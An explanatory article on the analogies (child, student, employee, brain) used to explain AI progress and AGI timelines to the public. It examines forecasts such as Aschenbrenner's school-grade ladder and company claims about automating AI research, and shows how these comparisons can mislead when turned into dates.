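# Analogies used to explain AI progress and AGI timelines to the public

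## What a comparison must supply before it can give a date

People who explain artificial intelligence (AI) to non-specialists rely heavily on comparisons, and four are the most common. In the first, AI is like a child whose progress can be stated as an age, because every year it can do what a somewhat older person can do. In the second, AI is like a student who learns more material, gets higher exam marks, and is ready for research after passing the hardest exams. In the third, AI is like an employee who starts as an intern, taking up more time than the work is worth, and ends up doing whole jobs and then running departments. In the fourth, AI is like a brain, and as computers grow more powerful, they should be able to do what a human brain does once they match its computing power.

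All four are explanations that easily turn into forecasts. Someone who hears that AI was in high school two years ago and is in graduate school now will infer when it will graduate. People in the field use "timeline" to mean a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A careful timeline is a probability distribution (a 10% chance by one year, say, and a 50% chance by a later one), though newspapers usually report a single date.

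### How an analogy works

An analogy applies relations from a familiar thing, the source, to a less familiar one, the target, in order to explain or predict. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including the brain. This definition of analogy draws on Dedre Gentner's psychological account in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Gentner divides what people know about a thing into attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), and relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they drop attributes, such as the sun's color, and keep relations, such as one object revolving around another.

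People also leave some relations behind. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, yet people carry over only the difference in mass. Mass is part of a connected system in which it determines, together with attraction and distance, which body circles which. Temperature does not affect this. Gentner uses the term "systematicity" for this preference for chains of cause and effect over isolated facts.

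People choose which relations to carry over from an analogy's source by how tightly those relations connect there, before asking whether they are true of the target. This is awkward for anyone who wants a date from an analogy. Gentner defends separating the two steps, arguing that an analogy that conveyed only what the hearer already believed could teach nothing new. But the imported claims must then be checked separately. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an encyclopedia entry on the research since, calls these claims candidate inferences. They must fit the mapping consistently and not contradict what is known about the target, and they should also bear on the hearer's purpose, if there is one.

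Comparing AI to a child makes listeners think of how a child develops, rather than of isolated details such as milk teeth. Time passes, so the child grows, and so it gains abilities in a familiar order until it becomes an adult. People tend to carry over causal chains like this from one subject to another, and this one includes a schedule. The comparison doesn't show whether machines will follow that schedule, and a listener can easily forget to ask.

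In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested whether people reason with analogies or only borrow their vocabulary. They used electricity, which some people picture as water in pipes and others as a crowd pushing through passages. The two pictures should produce different mistakes. For example, two resistors (components that hold back current) side by side in a circuit let through more current than one. This is obvious to someone who pictures a resistor as a gate, because two gates let more people through, but easy to miss for someone who pictures it as an obstruction in a pipe, because two obstructions sound worse than one. The water picture is more helpful for batteries, because the height of the water in stacked or adjacent tanks stands in for voltage, while the crowd picture has nothing as convenient.

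In the first experiment, 36 students answered questions about such circuits and then reported how they had pictured the current. Seven had pictured water throughout and shown that they understood it, and eight had pictured a crowd throughout. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries and the crowd group did better on resistors. In the second experiment, the researchers taught each of 18 students one of three pictures: a pump, a water tank or a crowd of mice. When asked about the side-by-side resistors, 93% of the mouse group said the current would be at least as great as with one resistor, compared with 63% of the pump and tank groups combined.

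The other prediction failed. Students who had learned the tank picture did no better on batteries than anyone else. When the researchers asked them about water, only about a third of their answers were right, so they lacked the understanding they were supposed to apply to batteries. The samples were tiny, and the second experiment gave its students only one page of teaching. Still, the two experiments together are decent evidence that the choice of source affects which errors a listener makes, and that listeners carry over their errors about the source. A person with mistaken ideas about how children develop will apply those ideas to AI when it is compared to a child.

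### How developers make a language model

Checking what an analogy suggests about AI takes some knowledge of AI itself. Most of the AI that the public hears about is built around language models, neural networks that first learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, explains in plain terms how developers produce one.

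A neural network consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The units are called neurons, though the report describes them as only "loosely inspired" by the ones in brains. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the model has learned.

1. Developers collect and clean an enormous quantity of text and other data, much of it from the internet.
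2. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in that data. Whenever it gets something wrong, an algorithm nudges the weights so that the error shrinks. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
3. In post-training, developers refine the result. Some of this is more practice on chosen examples. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.
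4. Developers wrap the model in a product, with a chat window, web search, filters and other tools.
5. People use it. The weights now ordinarily stay as training left them. The model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which costs computation and often improves the answer, but the effort leaves no trace in the weights.
6. Later the developers may train the model further, connect it to fresh sources of facts, or replace it with a successor.

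Comparing AI to a growing child treats a series of products as if it were one individual. A child changes a little every day, but a given language model changes when its developer retrains it and does not mature in between. Each new model results from decisions about money, chips, data and method, so the claim that AI gains two years of age per year describes an industry's output. That output may well be steady, but no process inside the model drives it the way biology drives a child's growth, so the steadiness needs separate evidence.

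### What counts as arriving

The milestone in most timelines is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. CBS News' glossary for general readers, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, similarly defines it as AI that matches humans in learning, reasoning and cognitive performance. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025.

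In September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Part of the trouble is that "AGI" can refer to how broad a system's abilities are or to how high they reach, a distinction George Musser draws in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares mainly about breadth can therefore hold that AGI has already arrived, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took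 up the term before business did, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, which current models do not. These people agree on most of the facts about the machines but disagree about what counts as AGI. A dated forecast cannot turn out right or wrong unless it includes a definition.

### Position, speed and destination

A date needs three inputs. One is the present position, which says how far AI has come on some scale. The others are a speed along that scale and a destination on it. The remaining distance is the destination minus the position, and then:

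time left = remaining distance ÷ speed

As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI is now at "age 24", gains 2 years of age per calendar year, and counts as AGI at "age 35", the age of an experienced professional. It would gain the remaining 11 years of age in 5.5 calendar years.

The division is trivial, and it lends its neatness to numbers that may not deserve it. Changing one input at a time gives this:

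| Change to the example | Remaining distance | Speed per year | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 5.5 years |
| AI is really at age 20 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 years |
| AI gains only 1 year of age per year | 11 | 1 | 11 years |
| AGI means age 45 | 21 | 2 | 10.5 years |
| The scale shows half of the remaining work | 22 | 2 | 11 years |

Modest uncertainty about several inputs at once widens the range of answers further. If the position is anywhere from 22 to 26 and the speed anywhere from 1 to 3, the answer ranges from 3 to 13 years, even if everyone agrees on the destination. The formula also assumes a constant speed. If AI gains 2 years of age in the first year, 3 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, it gains the same 11 years of age in about 3.4 years.

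The "half" in the last row of the table can mean something worse than a doubling. Suppose AGI takes 70 units of progress, of which the age scale records 35, and nobody has started on the other 35. On the scale, AI looks more than two-thirds of the way there (24 out of 35), but it has covered only about a third of the total (24 out of 70), and the remaining 46 units take 23 years at 2 per year. If researchers work on both halves at once, each at 2 per year, the neglected half finishes last, after 17.5 years. If they have no idea how to make headway on the neglected half, progress on it is zero and the formula gives no date. If the unrecorded half has instead kept pace all along, the original estimate of 5.5 years was right. The age scale shows the same position (24), speed (2 per year) and endpoint (35) in all of these cases, so someone who looks only at the scale can't tell which one is true.

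This is roughly the complaint of critics who think the usual comparisons leave out undiscovered ideas, perhaps many. It does not prove that anything is missing, but a forecaster who uses the scale should give a reason to think it is complete.

Comparisons can still be useful. "About as good as a graduate student" gives a newcomer a sense of where AI is now that a page of test scores would not. A series of such labels, like the school ladder that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, conveys that progress has been fast. But the listener should ask who made the comparison and how, because one system can get very different scores even on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for scoring AI systems) in which the system must work out the aims of unfamiliar environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard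 set-up and, according to the AGI Society, 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If a test score can depend that much on the set-up, a comparison that gives an AI system an age in years should come with a wide margin of error.

A comparison needs a rate of progress to give a date, and it can wrongly take that rate from its source. Children age one year per year regardless of spending, but AI progress has no guaranteed pace. The sources of its gains have already shifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. An average speed over past years combines these gains. That average may continue to hold, but the reasons to expect it would have to come from chips, budgets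 and research rather than from how children grow.

Listeners are least likely to notice the end point that a comparison implies. Children become adults and students graduate, so a listener who accepts either as a model for AI progress also accepts an end point. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" for a machine. A system could pass it in one skill while falling short in another, and the forecaster would have to decide which skill the date was about.

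## AI as a child or student moving up through school

People compared computers to children before the field of AI had a name, at first as a plan for building a machine. Turing (1950) wanted a computer to do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a program good enough to play would need at most about a billion binary digits. If they discarded none of their work, sixty programmers each writing a thousand digits a day, as Turing did, could produce that in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion).

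Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly. Because an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program by hand. The experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

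Some of the teaching Turing proposed would use rewards and punishments, a recognisable form of reinforcement learning. The machine would become more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward, and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. Turing thought each reward or punishment would give the pupil very little information, so the teacher would also need another channel, such as a language for giving orders. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, much as developers of language models are today.

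Turing did not measure the machine's progress by a child's age, though. The closest he came to a schedule was to assume that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

### From preschool to high school in four years

The best-known modern version does measure progress. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Its first chapter, Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The chapter grades three of OpenAI's language models by what would have been impressive in a child:

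| Model | Grade | What it could do | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | String together a few plausible sentences, but barely count to five | About 4 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | Write several coherent paragraphs, correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic | About 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | Write and debug sophisticated code, beat most high-schoolers on standard exams | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ |

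Aschenbrenner projects the next grade by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He starts with computation. GPT-4's training used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2's, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. That growth was unusually fast. The longer-term trend for leading AI systems is about 0.5 OOMs a year, slightly more than tripling each year.

Next come better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. Researchers have measured this best in image recognition, where efficiency improved by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. The research group Epoch AI estimates a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Adding the two gives the growth in "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms:

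3.5 to 4 OOMs from computation + 1 to 2 OOMs from algorithms = roughly 4.5 to 6 OOMs

Aschenbrenner also describes a third kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples include having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, giving it tools, and training it further on people's ratings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the same underlying GPT-4 went from 5% on a set of its tasks to 20% with the training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and tools. Aschenbrenner thinks unhobbling has mattered about as much as the growth in computation, but he leaves it out of the sum because he can't put it on the same scale.

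For the four years after GPT-4, he expects another 2 to 3 orders of magnitude from computation and 1 to 3 from algorithms, for a total of 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5. He reasons that if the last jump of this size turned a preschooler into a smart high-schooler, the next should produce something that outperforms people with PhDs.

The best guess is higher than the trends alone would give:

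(0.5 + 0.5) OOMs a year × 4 years = 4 OOMs

The missing OOM, a factor of ten, would most likely come from more spending. Aschenbrenner calls 2 OOMs of extra computation very likely by the end of 2027, but a third would take a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls only plausible. (He counts four years of growth, but nearly five separate GPT-4's release in March 2023 from the end of 2027, which narrows the gap a little.) At one OOM a year, a jump as big as the last one takes 4.5 to 6 years and ends somewhere between 2027 and 2029. A delay of a year or two would be a small error for such a bold forecast. Still, he writes that the forecast requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph", and extending those lines gives somewhat less growth than the forecast needs.

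Aschenbrenner also offers a simpler version that doesn't require counting orders of magnitude, in which AI grows up about three times as fast as a child. He doesn't show the calculation, but if a preschooler is 4 and a high-schooler is 16, AI gained 12 years of age in 4 calendar years. Another 4 years at that speed would take it to 28, about the age when many people finish a PhD.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges risks to his forecast, mainly that developers could run out of training text. Meta's Llama 3 model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public archive of the web contains only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He is still optimistic, based on another comparison with a student. A person studying a dense mathematics textbook reads a few pages, discusses them, tries some problems, fails and tries again, whereas a model in pretraining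 skims the whole book once. Developers might get far more out of the same text by making models study it properly. Like Turing, he uses the comparison here as a source of ideas about training, which doesn't require assigning the model a school grade. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts across the series more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

### "PhD-level"

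OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, made the same comparison to stages of schooling at Dartmouth College's engineering school on June 8, 2024, days after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. According to Digital Trends, Murati called GPT-3 "toddler-level", said GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. The Decoder reports that when the interviewer pressed for a date, Murati said "a year and a half, let's say". *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the college's own account, also includes the words "for specific tasks".

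Those words were gone by August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. In the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Sam Altman describes GPT-3 as feeling like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), compares using the model to chatting with a helpful friend who has "PhD-level intelligence". IEEE Spectrum reports that Altman also called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path of AGI", so listeners heard the school comparison alongside a claim about the distance to AGI. A month earlier, Elon Musk had also used the comparison, describing the latest version of the chatbot Grok as "better than PhD level in everything".

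The label "PhD-level" annoyed people with quite different views of AI. In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, Elliott (2024), a Dartmouth student, complained that the moderator never asked Murati what the label meant. As far as Elliott could tell, it meant a higher score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions. In September 2025, Demis Hassabis, then head of OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. According to Futurism, he said current systems had some capabilities at that level but lacked the reasoning of great scientists, who can spot a pattern in one subject and apply it to another.

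Whether GPT-5 deserved the label depends on which part of a PhD it refers to, and the case is good for the exams. The test Elliott mentioned is GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions so specialised that people with PhDs in other sciences score barely above chance after half an hour with Google. Aschenbrenner says people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%. OpenAI reports 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, the version that reasons for longest.

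In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposes a more demanding standard, that the term should mean the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many PhD programs test this with an oral exam on a list of papers. Fortnow questioned GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper proves the method optimal and the other proves that it isn't, so a candidate has to understand what "optimal" means in each. Fortnow found the answers a little too technical but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed.

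A PhD requires significant original research as well as passing an oral exam, and Fortnow had never got a language model to make real progress on an open question. That objection was reasonable in September 2025 but is now out of date, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have since solved major open problems. The PhD label therefore fits AI systems better now than when Altman used it, but that does not make it accurate for GPT-5.

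### What the ladder gets right

The ladder is still a good explanation, because few people have a feel for the difference between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, while everyone knows roughly how a four-year-old differs from a sixteen-year-old. Someone who hears the three grades once will remember them, and will remember that AI moved through them in four years.

The grades also had some basis in exam results. GPT-4 outscored the vast majority of high-schoolers on tests such as the SAT and Advanced Placement exams. Less than a year earlier, the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored well below the median student on many of these tests. In 2020 researchers built a benchmark called MMLU to match the hardest exams that high school and college students take, and within about three years the best models scored around 90%.

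The school ladder is most useful for correcting people who judge AI by a model they tried some time ago. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the economist Bryan Caplan, who had a perfect record in public bets. GPT-3.5 got a D on Caplan's economics midterm, and in January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would get an A before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Machine learning researchers made the same mistake about MATH, a benchmark of problems from high school competitions. The best models solved about 5% of the problems in 2021, and researchers who answered a survey expected little progress in the years ahead. By the middle of 2022 the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Caplan and the researchers knew how good the current models were but underestimated the speed of improvement. The ladder is best at conveying that speed.

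### Where the grades come from

Knowing that AI is improving quickly is not enough to predict when AGI will arrive. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, which retells Aschenbrenner's argument for general readers, splits it into two claims. The first is that effective compute can grow by another five orders of magnitude by 2027, and the second is that this growth will bring an increase in ability comparable to the last one. Budgets, chip orders and measurements of efficiency are relevant to the first claim. The second requires a way to compare increases in ability, and Aschenbrenner uses school grades.

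Nobody measured the grades. Aschenbrenner plots effective compute against the year, with each step up the axis standing for a factor of ten, and then writes the grades in beside it by hand. The estimates of computation would come out much the same whoever made them. The grades did not, as Murati's and Altman's versions show. To compare them, suppose that a toddler is 2, an elementary schooler 8, a high-schooler 16, a college student 20 and a new PhD 28. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out about three years apart, which gives:

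| Who assigned the grades | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Years of age gained per calendar year | Calendar years from GPT-4 to a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 8 | 16 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Murati | 2 | 16 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Altman | 16 | 20 | 1.3 | 6 |

All three had worked at OpenAI and were describing the same two models, yet the fastest speed is three and a half times the slowest. Altman's own comparisons also imply different speeds. At the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, reaching PhD level should have taken six more years, but Altman said models had reached it in less than two and a half. Progress may have sped up that much, but it seems likelier that Altman was giving an impression, since he said only that GPT-3 "sort of felt" like a high school student. Such impressions are a good way to describe a product, but they are too imprecise for calculating the rate of progress.

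Test results don't settle which school level AI has reached, because the answer depends on the test. The MATH paper reports that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% on its benchmark. By that standard, AI had overtaken that student by mid-2022, before the release of the model that Aschenbrenner calls a high-schooler.

Even if everyone agreed on the grades so far, predicting the next one would require assuming that equal steps in OOMs produce equal steps in schooling. Aschenbrenner does have evidence that more effective compute reliably makes models better. OpenAI found a consistent trend in GPT-4's performance on coding problems across a millionfold range of computation. But this trend relates computation to test scores, and doesn't show how many points on a test make up a school year. It also isn't obvious that getting from preschool to high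 school is as big a step as getting from high school to a PhD. Each takes around 12 years, but in rich countries nearly every child manages the first and only a small minority of adults manage the second, which suggests that the second is much harder. It might be easier for an AI system, but the school analogy can't show whether it is.

Unhobbling makes the grades harder to check. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that GPT-4 could not do many things a smart high-schooler can, but he attributes most of these failures to hobbling and maintains that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". The grade then describes what GPT-4 could do with better tools and training, so almost any failure of the real GPT-4 is compatible with it. He was partly right, since METR's results show that there was hidden ability to release. But the grade can be tested only if he says in advance which failures better tools and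 training will fix, and by when.

He is candid about the comparison itself, which he calls "difficult and flawed" and "highly imperfect", though still informative. These warnings come early, next to the descriptions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the end of the chapter the child has "just graduated high school" and will soon be taking the reader's job. (Whether a system with such uneven skills can have a human age at all is a further dispute.)

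Critics have also objected that the graph conflates computation, calendar time and growing up, which makes AI seem to mature as naturally as a child does. In AI, the three can advance at different rates. A better algorithm could add an order of magnitude of effective computation in a month, and the next order of magnitude could add less ability than the one before.

A teacher can predict what a six-year-old will be able to do at sixteen because millions of children with much the same biology have already grown up, and the teacher knows what adults are like. No earlier generation of AI systems has gone from GPT-2's level to that of a human researcher, so there is no record of how long this takes or whether the last part is slow.

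Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the speed to last. In an addendum to the same chapter, he explains that the 2020s are a one-off because companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to hundreds of billions only once, chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once, and most of the scientists who could move into the field will have done so. He expects more than 10 OOMs over the decade and a "slow slog" from the early 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he writes, it may be a long way off. On the ladder, an AI that had reached "16" when spending stopped growing could stay there for a long time.

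## AI as an employee rising from intern to expert

Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI to a student advancing through school ends with a graduate about to take the reader's job. Another common analogy continues from there, describing AI by the job it could hold. AI begins as an intern, becomes a junior employee, and goes on to replace whole jobs and then whole firms. This analogy measures progress by the work AI can do in place of people, rather than by exams.

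### What each promotion means

At the first stage, AI is not worth supervising. A manager with an eight-hour task can do it personally or delegate it. Delegating takes time for explaining the task and checking the result, and if the result is no good the manager has to do the task anyway:

manager's time = explaining and checking + (chance of failure × 8 hours)

With invented numbers, the first three stages look like this:

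| Stage | Chance of success | Explaining and checking | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth supervising | 30% | 3 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Useful intern | 60% | 3 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Reliable junior | 90% | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

If a manager could do a task in eight hours, and explaining it and checking the result take three, delegating saves time on average once the success rate exceeds 37.5%. An AI system that improves steadily from 30% to 45% therefore goes from wasting time to saving it, and its users may think it improved suddenly. This assumes that the manager catches every failure, which is optimistic. A junior employee whose mistakes are hard to spot can do more harm than an intern whose work is obviously bad.

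The fourth stage, replacing a whole job, is harder than doing most of the job's tasks, because somebody still has to do the rest. If AI does 90% of the work in ten identical jobs, one person can handle what remains. The employer might then cut nine jobs, or keep all ten people and do ten times as much.

At the fifth stage, AI replaces a firm, so it also has to decide what work is worth doing, divide it up and check it. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had a five-level internal scale that starts with chatbots and ends at this stage, with AI that can do the work of an organization.

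### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay gave a popular version of the fourth stage, the "drop-in remote worker". He expected that by 2027 companies would take on AI much as they hire remote employees. It would read the company's documents, message colleagues, use the same software as they do, and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire five minutes into the first day, who isn't much use yet because they know nothing about the company. To become a remote worker, AI would need that background knowledge, the ability to operate a computer, and the ability to think for much longer. He estimated that if a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred, or several minutes' worth, so a week of work would take about 1,000 times as many.

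Aschenbrenner also used the comparison to forecast adoption. Companies have to rearrange their work to get much out of a chatbot, but an AI remote worker would fit into the arrangements they already have for people. He therefore expected many firms to skip the intermediate systems and the economic effect to arrive abruptly.

So far, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) have required more skill from their users than "drop-in" implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August its median researcher used over $600 of computation a day on agents, while one at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Some of that gap must come from differences in their work, but Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) attributes it to a few people being comfortable running many agents while most use them hesitantly. Anthropic's *Agentic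 coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's Claude programming agent and found that Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject.

### OpenAI's deadline for an intern

In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's target dates for two of the job titles: an "automated AI research intern" in September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" in March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* describes it as a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman admitted that OpenAI might miss both goals entirely, but the specific months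 make them much easier to check than most AGI predictions.

The next month, in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company wrote that systems able to beat the smartest people in some intellectual contests "seem more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". In context, this is a loose way of saying that AI was nearer the end than the beginning, and the same sentence concedes that the systems had serious weaknesses. Even as a measurement, 80% would give no date without a starting point. At a constant speed, the last fifth of a journey takes a quarter as long as the first four-fifths:

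| When the journey began | Time taken to reach 80% | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's paper, 1950 | 75 years | 2044 |
| The breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 13 years | Early 2029 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 6.75 years | Mid-2027 |

OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 was 28 months away, which implies that the journey began 112 months earlier, in mid-2016. That was soon after the company was founded, but nothing in the post suggests that anyone did this calculation.

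On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can complete "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It also said it was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. It also complains that the evidence is mostly about spending, which is a little harsh, since OpenAI also reported rising success rates on the tasks its researchers delegated. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The definition covers tasks several times as long, and OpenAI says that the need for steering grows with complexity.

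The announcement can still be true, because interns need a lot of help and the definition includes human direction. But "intern" is an undemanding title, and the next one is quite different. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents produce. An automated researcher would have to do much more of this work. Readers can't tell from the two job titles whether the 18 months between the deadlines are enough.

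Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at this kind of judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is still a much smaller task than choosing a good project.

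The employee comparison can also mislead people who read the announcement carefully. OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. It calculated agent-workdays by dividing the total hours that agents ran by eight, so 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. Kahn reported the figure as more than three days of research *output* for each human day. A human employee's working time and output are close enough that people rarely separate them, but an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

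### Counting delegated work

The best argument for comparing AI to an employee is that the comparison addresses what most people want to know, which is how much work people now hand over to AI and how often they have to step in. That information is useful to employers and to voters who worry about their jobs, who learn little from an AI's score on a physics test.

Job titles also remain useful after AI has mastered the available tests. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic used this standard because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. But to judge whether Opus 4.6 met the standard, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16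 employees.

Anthropic has since tried to measure delegation more systematically, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it says AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

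By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. The estimate comes from AI ratings of internal messages and other records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

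Google DeepMind published figures in October that sound much less dramatic. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, says that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human steering or contribution. The share of changes that people delegated completely to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

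Anyone who draws lines through these figures gets wildly different dates for complete delegation:

- Anthropic's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that pace the other 74 points take another 18 months, until February 2028.
- The same share grew about 26-fold in those six months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 100% within another two and a half months, in November 2026.
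- Google DeepMind's share rose by 4.4 points in five months. At that pace the other 88 points take 100 months, until January 2035.

The companies also measured different things. A task that Claude "leads" can still involve human supervision and correction, so it might not count as completely delegated at Google DeepMind. The tasks people delegate last are probably the hardest to delegate, which is a reason to distrust all three lines.

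A deeper problem, raised by a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people at a company do 100 units of work, and AI adds 35 units of small experiments and tidying up that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI now does 26% of the work (35 out of 135), but it has replaced none of the original 100 units. Anthropic's 26% surely includes some replacement, but the figure alone can't show how much.

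The share of work AI does also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. Similarly, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in its own research.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, despite the large amount of code written by AI. The finding drew on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of progress, which had risen slightly faster since April, though the change was not statistically significant. But the following month, the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement, with AI helping to build better AI, was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google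 DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. METR later concluded that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. Measurements of the pace of research are therefore more useful for forecasting AGI than the share of work that AI does.

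### What a job title leaves out

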